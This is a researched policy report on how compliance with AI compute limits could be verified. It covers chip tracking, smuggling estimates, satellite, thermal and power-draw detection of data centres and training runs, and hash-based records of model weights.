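The commercial software is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their own servers and which sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia (NVIDIA, 2026). Enrolment was optional when Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025. By November 2026 the company required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking partner status, and on 30 November it extended the requirement to all *neoclouds* (specialised firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes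 with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia has named no penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not set a deadline or explained how it will verify locations during audits. The software's cryptographic identity check works on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

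Chip owners who cooperate can install software that confirms where their chips are. A smuggler would not install it, and a missing signal is suspicious only if somebody has a list of the chips that should be sending one.

Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act unanimously in March 2026, and on 3 December it received the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not force companies to adopt location tracking, accepts some existing security practices and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems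 With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not say that they must be random or a surprise. This criticism is fair, since an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but the company's announcement of 30 November makes his account more believable.

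### What smuggling shows about tracking today

US export controls offer the best test so far of how well anyone follows chips, because many people have had a strong reason to evade the controls since October 2022. The most recent thorough estimate is from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) concludes that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

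Epoch AI made two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China, one from export-side evidence and one from the Chinese market. For the first, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that investigators detect a quarter of the total. This gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell and allowed for chips that bypass dealers, reaching about 700,000. It gave the export-side estimate more weight when combining the two.

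| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers from CNAS. All three depend on guesses about unobserved activity. The top of Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents above the bottom, a difference equal to 130 clusters of the size our inspectors were looking for.

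The Super Micro prosecution and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost 90% of the alleged volume. The Megaspeed case involves the kind of count an inspector would make. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving some 50,000 unexplained. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. The dispute remains unresolved after more than a year of American and Singaporean investigations because outsiders cannot inspect either company's records.

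Customs figures provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The figures show a flow through Malaysia but do not identify the sellers or buyers.

BIS is poorly equipped to follow up. CNAS found that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though it had far more work from 2022. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect that this would still be too little, so they favour methods that private companies or accredited auditors can carry out.

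### Chips made before tracking began

A registry that opens next year will miss the millions of chips already shipped. Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. The chips that Fleet Intelligence covers amount to less than 2% of that total.

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of chips, based on chipmakers' sales records and any government registries. They expect it to find the great majority of chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of them, house them in large data centres and already have to keep records for export controls. This seems right for the legal trade, but the records of smuggled chips are false or stop early. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments could also press companies under their control to falsify records.

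Even a census that traced 99% of those seven million GPUs would miss 70,000, enough for seven hidden clusters of 10,000. Their owners could decline any software update that would let others locate the chips. Aarne and Petrie hope to recall some of the older chips and fit them with protective hardware, but this also requires finding them first. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, reasoning that anyone buying enough of them to matter would attract attention.

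At the failure rate measured at the supercomputing centre, about 9,800 of a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s would still work after five years, although the rate may rise as chips age. They would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but could still do almost as much training as they can today.

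## What does a large AI data centre show to the outside?

To use a hidden stock of 10,000 chips, the owner has to switch them on, and they then draw electricity and give off heat. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server becomes heat. A 10 MW data centre has to get rid of as much heat as 5,000 two-kilowatt room heaters running day and night. Running twice as many chips of the same type takes about twice the cooling, and at most large sites the cooling machinery stands outdoors.

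### What stands around the building

Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers do most of the cooling. In a cooling tower, warm water from the building meets a stream of air, and some of it evaporates, carrying heat away. From above, towers look like a row of blocks with a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans, which passes the heat to a refrigerant and then blows air over it. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide to what analysts can see from orbit, puts the image resolution needed for most features at 50 centimetres per pixel, and for chiller fans at better than 30 centimetres.

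Data centres also need a substation, where transformers lower the grid voltage to a usable level, and backup generators. The generators are usually diesel units in rows along the walls, and have no fans on top, which helps to tell them from chillers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI data centres, uses the combination of cooling plant, generators and substation to tell a data centre from a factory or a warehouse. A warehouse of the same size has lorries at its loading bays instead of this equipment.

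In China and the Gulf, owners often put the substation inside a building, where only the cables show that it is there.

Owners size all this equipment for the same peak load, so the capacity of one part roughly indicates the capacity of the others. Observers learn generator capacity mostly from paperwork. Diesel engines pollute, so American owners need an air quality permit, which lists the number and capacity of the engines. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install backup capacity for far less power than they use.

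Substations are a cruder guide to a data centre's power supply. At Colossus, the Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in 2024, the local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that another of about the same size would also supply 150 MW, which matched the extra capacity the utility later announced. The method worked because the first substation's capacity was already public.

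### From fans to megawatts to chips

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans, predict fairly well how much heat a unit can remove. Its analysts count the units, multiply by the predicted capacity of each, and subtract an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the *IT power*, the electricity available to the computers. To get the peak power of the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI multiplies the IT power by 1.2 if a very large company such as Google runs it, and by 1.4 for most other owners.

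The model can be tested on Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Seven cooling towers stand beside one of its buildings, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions. The two figures are within 1% of each other, but cooling capacity only sets an upper limit on the computing inside. Epoch AI estimates the combined IT power of the site's three buildings at 237 MW, so the towers at this one building could remove almost all the site's heat. Either Google has installed far more cooling than its present computers need, or the estimate of IT power is low.

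The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, offers enough data to follow the whole chain. Satellite images show rows of boxes with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identifies as air-cooled chillers. It has six estimates of the total power of one building, some from the chillers, some from reported power or chip numbers. They run from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The building's chips are Nvidia Blackwells, the generation after the H100. Assume a rated power of 1,200 watts for each chip, and multiply by 1.74 for the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. Then:

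147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

105 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 50,000 chips

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that the site's developer, Crusoe, has disclosed the same number, 50,000 Blackwells per building. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Crusoe's own statements probably informed some of the six estimates. The lowest of the six implies about 47,500 chips and the highest about 65,000.

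Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents for the whole site. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Abilene, that range is about 590 to 1,150 MW and, if the error carries over to the chip count, 730,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The chip range is about 700,000 wide, seventy times the size of the hidden cluster our inspectors were looking for, so somebody could add 10,000 undeclared chips to a site like Abilene without visibly changing such an estimate.

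The factor of 1.4 may also be optimistic. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of those figures. Manufacturers' data would allow a true cooling capacity anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. For Colossus, the calculation gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the type of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's cooling tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the machines there were air-cooled condensers.

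A bigger problem for satellite analysis is that one very large site has no external cooling equipment. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, has about 1,037 MW of IT power and cools its halls directly with air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimated its capacity from finished roofs, generators, regulatory filings and company statements. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud division said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI already considered operational. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips use more power in less space. For now, without regulatory filings or company statements, an analyst would have to estimate a similar building's capacity from its roof and generators.

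Even an exact figure for power leaves the number of chips uncertain, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. The data centre researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the quantity or type of chips in a building. Epoch AI's later work suggests that they were too pessimistic about quantity at large American sites, where documents supply the missing information. They were right about type, which Epoch AI usually infers from what the owner was buying at the time.

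### The largest sites in late 2026

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known sites and, for comparison, a large Chinese one. The figures come from Epoch AI's directory as of late November and its *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
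| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but does less computing, because its Amazon chips do less per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, so an analyst who estimated its computing power from its cooling towers and assumed Nvidia chips would overestimate it by a factor of about two and a half. By the arithmetic in the opening section, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans, in about three weeks.

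These rankings go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still had New Carlisle in first place and Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Epoch AI reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (*AI data centers*) and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach about 2,263 MW by 2028.

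Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Cooling and other overheads bring their total capacity to about 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cited an earlier figure of 15% from the same project, so researchers using public information are finding more over time. By the same estimate, 21% to 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is in buildings missing from the best public map. Epoch AI mostly looks for sites of about 100 MW and above that started up in 2024 or later, so some of the missing capacity is in older or smaller buildings that nobody is hiding.

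### Watching a site come to life

A finished data centre changes little from one month to the next, but building one takes a year or more and is hard to miss. Satellites can follow construction from the clearing of the land to the installation of the last chiller. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are enough to show when the roofs go on. Before that, sharper images can show the foundations, from which an analyst may be able to estimate how many rows of server racks the hall will hold. Once the roof is on, an analyst can get this view only from archived images.

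Construction images can also be used to check an owner's claims. The Emirati company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, and an image from the previous day confirmed this. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken less than three weeks earlier. Parts of the steel frame still seemed to be missing in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and a vaguely worded milestone in a treaty declaration would be similarly hard to verify.

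Counting machines against a permit is easier. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After local complaints the company began to remove the extra turbines, and by October satellite pictures showed 12, against a new allowance of 15. This case had most of what a treaty inspection would need, including a declared limit and an outside count. Local people and campaigners could also lawfully fly over the site, which an inspectorate cannot expect everywhere.

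It takes closer inspection to tell whether a completed building is running. Epoch AI has followed Huawei's site at Horinger in China, where it can see few permits. It treated a building as operational when the fans on the cooling towers showed coloured smears, which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment while the blades turn. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked in front also suggested that a building was running, while a crane over the roof suggested unfinished work. Epoch AI could not determine the number of chips from satellite images alone, so it relied partly on a local report that about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area were in use.

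Thermal imaging can show more directly whether a data centre is running. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling units were in place across the roof but completely cold, so SynMax concluded in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that the building was not yet running. In March 2026 the British firm SatVu launched a satellite with a thermal camera that resolves 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish one building's heat from its neighbours'. It might help with sites like New Carlisle, where the cooling plant is not visible but warm air still has to leave the building. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research.

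A warm roof is weak evidence of the kind of work the chips are doing. Epoch AI estimates that data centres' power draw typically averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Changes in power draw over hours and days are evidence about the workload, but a photograph doesn't record them.

### Links between chips and between sites

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip needs the combined corrections from all the others after every training step. Inside a data centre, this traffic runs over short cables between the racks. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that none of it is visible externally, and that the traffic that does cross the boundary (downloads of data, software updates, saved copies of the model) is modest and irregular. A hall full of chips with fast links between them can train a frontier model, while a hall with the same chips and slow links may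 be fit only for serving customers, but the two look identical from outside.

Traffic between sites has to travel through optical fibre. Laying new long-distance cable requires trenches, rights of way and usually permits to cross roads and railways, so the work leaves public records and a line of disturbed soil. But the cable is a poor measure of a data centre's size. If a model has a trillion weights and the correction to each takes two bytes, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A modern pair of fibres carries some tens of terabits a second, so a single pair could move it in about a second. Fibre routes also carry all kinds of ordinary traffic, and a company that leases capacity on an existing cable digs no trench.

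Developers can also cut the traffic between sites by having each site train alone for a hundred steps and then share the accumulated changes, instead of exchanging corrections after every step. This reduces traffic about a hundredfold but makes the result somewhat worse. Companies have been moving away from single-site training anyway, since few places can supply a gigawatt. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres at once. In November 2025 Microsoft presented its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin as one system joined by a dedicated fibre network. At a much smaller scale, the start-up Prime Intellect reported in May 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model on computers scattered around the world.

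*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that a research network linking 40 Chinese cities went live on 3 December 2025 and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. No independent source has confirmed the 98% figure, and it does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network.

Assuming that a frontier run sits in one place let a verifier judge each site separately. Under a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could watch 130 MW sites closely and worry much less about 13 MW sites. If ten of the smaller sites can work on one model, the verifier has to add them together, which requires knowing who controls each one, and satellite images cannot show that.

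Ownership is confusing even at known sites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion to 2.1 GW at Abilene, and that Microsoft has since arranged with Crusoe to take an adjacent 900 MW site. In a picture, the two sites will look like one campus.

How much splitting a data centre helps someone evade an agreement depends on the size of the pieces. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites will together have almost 3 GW of IT power by 2028 and are easy to find. If 130 MW were split into ten sites of 13 MW, each would still be large enough to stand out. With around a hundred sites of 1.3 MW, each would be hard to tell from an ordinary building. However, each would need its own lease, power connection and technicians. If each had a 3% chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 95%. But finding one small data centre of a very common kind would not prove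 that there was a secret training run.

### How small can a site be and still stand out?

Koopmanschap and Barten have done the most to set limits by size. They consider three facilities, each a tenth the size of the previous one, and ask what distinguishes each from the buildings around it.

| Facility | Equipment outside | Buildings that look similar | Data centres of at least this size worldwide | Signature |
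|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s) | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of its size | 335 to 1,325 | Distinctive |
| 1 MW (about 1,000 H100s) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | No direct estimate | Ambiguous |
| 0.1 MW (about 100 H100s) | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | Much of any town | 10,000 to 30,000 | None |

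A 10 MW AI data centre has an array of cooling towers beside a small building, which is unusual enough to attract attention. Its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site uses the same kind of chillers as a hotel. A 0.1 MW site uses a type of cooling equipment found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

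The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim. They had only 70% confidence in their range for sites of 10 MW and above, and thought it was probably too low because it missed company-owned sites and many in China. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, which supports Pilz and Heim's view that the range is too low. Chinese statistics define these classes by the number of racks, so some of the 633 may be below 10 MW.

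The direct evidence for a detection limit at 10 MW is thin and comes from one open study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier that uses satellite images to identify whether a building is a data centre. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

So few sites leave the detection limits very uncertain. A method that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four in a sample of four about 6% of the time. If the sample held 20 large sites and the program found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better tools. The physical argument about cooling towers is stronger evidence than the classifier's results, but it does not apply to a building cooled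 the way New Carlisle is.

Recognising a data centre is also easier than finding one. A success rate like Clymer's measures how often a program recognises known data centres, but a verifier searching a whole country would look mostly at other buildings. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, it would raise a thousand false alarms among a million candidates, probably more than the number of large data centres in the country.

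Cost also limits private analysts. High-resolution pictures sell for between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so even at the lowest price a single pass over an area the size of China would cost roughly $140 million. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centres. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after a newspaper had named the area. Its analysts then looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Epoch AI also says that sites under 100 MW are harder to find. A verifier can use pictures to confirm a suspected site of 10 MW or more, but will probably need a tip to find many sites well above that size.

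### Look-alikes, private power and concealment

Electricity records could provide leads, since a data centre draws nearly the same power at night as by day, while most commercial buildings do not. But many other customers have a flat load. The US government's energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A utility will notice a 10 MW load, but cannot tell from its size alone that the customer does AI. At 1 MW, the load could also come from a cold store, telephone exchange or large supermarket. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a picture or a visit. Only the utility has the readings, and a state under suspicion may forbid it to share them.

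A site that generates all its own power does not appear in the utility's records. Private generation is becoming normal because developers do not want to wait years for a grid connection, so a large data centre without one is much less suspicious than it would have been in the past. Abilene runs on a mix of on-site gas turbines and grid power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, draws on turbines across the state line. Gas turbines need fuel, and their tall exhaust stacks show up well from above, as at Colossus. Satellite analysts may therefore recover some of the information that inspectors lose without meter readings, if the turbines stand close enough to the data centre for anyone to connect the two.

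Deliberate concealment mainly weakens the evidence from a search that finds nothing. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret site of 10,000 chips. If nobody is trying to hide the site and a search would find it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 1%. If the state is hiding the site and a search would find it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 15%. Both success rates are illustrative, and nobody outside the intelligence services can supply real ones. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site even of 100,000 chips, but they think one that size would be difficult to conceal.

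Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. A building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power, and one with its own generators may still have an unusual number of cooling fans. In the example, a second independent search that also succeeds 30% of the time would lower the suspicion from 15% to 11% if it found nothing. Sensors that pick up vibration and noise from cooling machinery can add evidence, even for an underground site that no camera can see. They only work close to the machinery, so they are useful only once there is a specific site to check.

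## What remains to be inspected once a training run is over?

Inspectors can observe a training run only while it is under way, whereas a hidden data centre they miss this year will probably still be there next year, along with its chips. Suppose a company uses 10,000 H100s for a month to train a model past 10²⁵ FLOP, then goes back to serving customers. A week later, the same chips are in the same racks, drawing roughly the same power. The run's only product is a file of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, the file might be two terabytes, which an engineer can copy onto a single drive.

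To learn about a finished training run, inspectors need either an instrument that was running at the time or a record that nobody could alter afterwards, and someone has to set these up before the run starts.

### Missile silos and underground tests

Arms control has had to deal with both stocks and events. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that under some of their treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tracked each other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons by satellite and presumably with spies. Missile silos suited this method because, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, they are large, stay in one place, and do not look much like anything else. If cloud hid a silo on one pass, the satellite could photograph it on another. Other treaties added declarations and on-site inspections. They also relied on radar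 to follow missile test flights, which had to be observed as they happened.

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. Inspections were also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

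Today an international network of 300 stations detects the sound waves and airborne particles that nuclear tests release, and Baker found no known major failure in its record. A similar network would not work for AI because a training run, unlike an explosion, does not send waves through the ground to sensors in other countries. The sensor has to be at the data centre, so the inspected state has to agree to it. A large run lasts for weeks, however, so an instrument that misses it one day may detect it the next. As in 1963, a sensor can still detect that something happened without establishing what it was.

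### The rhythm of a run in progress

During a training run, power draw rises and falls about once a second, because the chips use more power computing corrections than exchanging them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) collects published measurements in which the computing phase fills 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The chips go through this cycle together, so the swings add up across the building. Inference normally has no such cycle, because requests arrive at random and the servers keep reshuffling them, which spreads the variation in power over many frequencies.

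A billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes would average out this cycle. The verifier therefore needs its own meter on the site's supply that takes at least two readings a second. Each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate in the simulations fell to 33%.

The rhythm of a real run also drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and hot or failing equipment can slow a run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm wandered widely. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector using a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It cuts the power record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and looks for a persistent rhythm that shifts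 only slowly. From five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. The researchers therefore also combined the evidence from successive windows. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole observation, they caught at least 87% of even the best-disguised runs within a day. Running a new test every day at each of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks would produce about 36 false alarms a year, which an inspectorate could probably handle.

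In an experiment with a small model, hiding a run also took more computation. The disguise that most often evaded the detector needed about 93% more to reach the same quality. If that held at full scale, a 29-day run would take 56 days on the same chips, giving the verifier almost twice as long to notice it. But in 25 of the 200 simulated runs with this disguise, the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would not have caught them however long it ran.

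All these detection rates come from simulated data. Measurements from whole data centres are proprietary, so the researchers generated power traces from a mathematical model. The model's training part is based on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces. If inference at a real site is more regular than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms or, with a stricter threshold, miss more training.

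Other loads with a similar cycle also trigger the detector, such as a scientific program that repeats the same calculation or a server that processes a large batch of stored requests. The chip's power-management circuit can do so too, and on one older Nvidia model it produced a cycle of roughly two to three seconds. An alarm therefore shows that a persistent, training-like rhythm was present, but not that training caused it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, which requires access to the equipment.

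The rhythm also doesn't show how large a run was, so the detector would flag even small training runs that an agreement might allow. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computation that a given power record allows. That limit is weak against an operator who is trying to cheat, but it tightens sharply if the verifier can re-run the declared work.

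### Measuring at the chip

A sensor next to the chip can distinguish more kinds of work than a meter at the site boundary. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded five-second traces of 17 AI models in training and inference, and of 25 other activities such as idling. A program that learned from some of the models then sorted the traces of the others into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip adjusts the model's weights, which never happens during inference.

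For this method, the verifier has to collect examples of forbidden work and hope that they resemble what a cheating operator would run. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip and a similar probe, but recorded only the work that the operator declares and flagged anything that did not match. On the test day, the chip served a model, with short bursts of training in between. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

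The recordings have to exist before monitoring can begin, and they must include everything the operator is allowed to do. When Kimpson left out idling and the reading of prompts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip stood idle. A verifier would notice this mistake at once. But if undeclared training gets into the recordings, the monitor can stop detecting training without any outward sign, so inspectors have to supervise the recording and periodically test the monitor with known training runs. The recordings also have to cover more than one session, because a monitor built from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

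An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing set it off almost continuously, and so did a training run that threw away every adjustment and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA inspections, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation. His experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. He did not test whether one probe could cover several chips, so a site with 100,000 chips would presumably need 100,000 probes, unless inspectors moved a smaller number around at random.

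### Records that outlast the run

If somebody saves the readings from a meter or probe, an inspector can examine them after the training run is over, and last year's power record is as easy to replay as yesterday's. The simplest records are the logs that data centres already keep of which customer used which chips, but the operator writes these logs and can rewrite them. Researchers have proposed two ways to make records that an operator could not change without being detected.

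Both depend on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. If an inspector holds the hash of a file, the owner can keep the file secret but cannot later substitute another.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a training run afterwards using hashes of the model's weights. During training, each chip holds part of the model in its memory. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy that part to the owner's storage and keep a hash of it on the chip. Months later, an inspector could pick a chip, match its serial number to a register, check it for tampering and read the hashes. The owner would then have to produce the history of the run behind each hash, including the training data, settings and intermediate weights.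 Even a small part of a model contains millions of numbers that depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, so Shavit expects a false history to be very hard to construct.

Inspectors need to examine only a sample, because one chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s under a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, who uses 10,000 of them to train a model to twice the limit. By the earlier arithmetic, the chips spend about a month reaching the limit and another month beyond it. Only snapshots from the second month prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped before then. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it will save three in a typical 30-day month, and the chance that it saves none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Then:

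Chance that a randomly chosen chip holds proof = 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

Chance that 24 randomly chosen chips include at least one with proof = 1 − 0.905²⁴ ≈ 91%

Inspecting 24 chips a month would catch this run about 90% of the time, and inspecting 47 would catch it 99% of the time. To succeed with probability *p* when each chip has a chance *q* of holding proof, inspectors must examine ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*) chips. The number depends on the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run. If the run used 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, enough to exceed the threshold of the strictest proposed ban within a month, *q* would fall to 0.95%, and inspectors would need about 240 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching it. If the owner had ten million chips, they would need about 24,000. This gives negotiators a reason to exempt small runs, much as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground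 tests.

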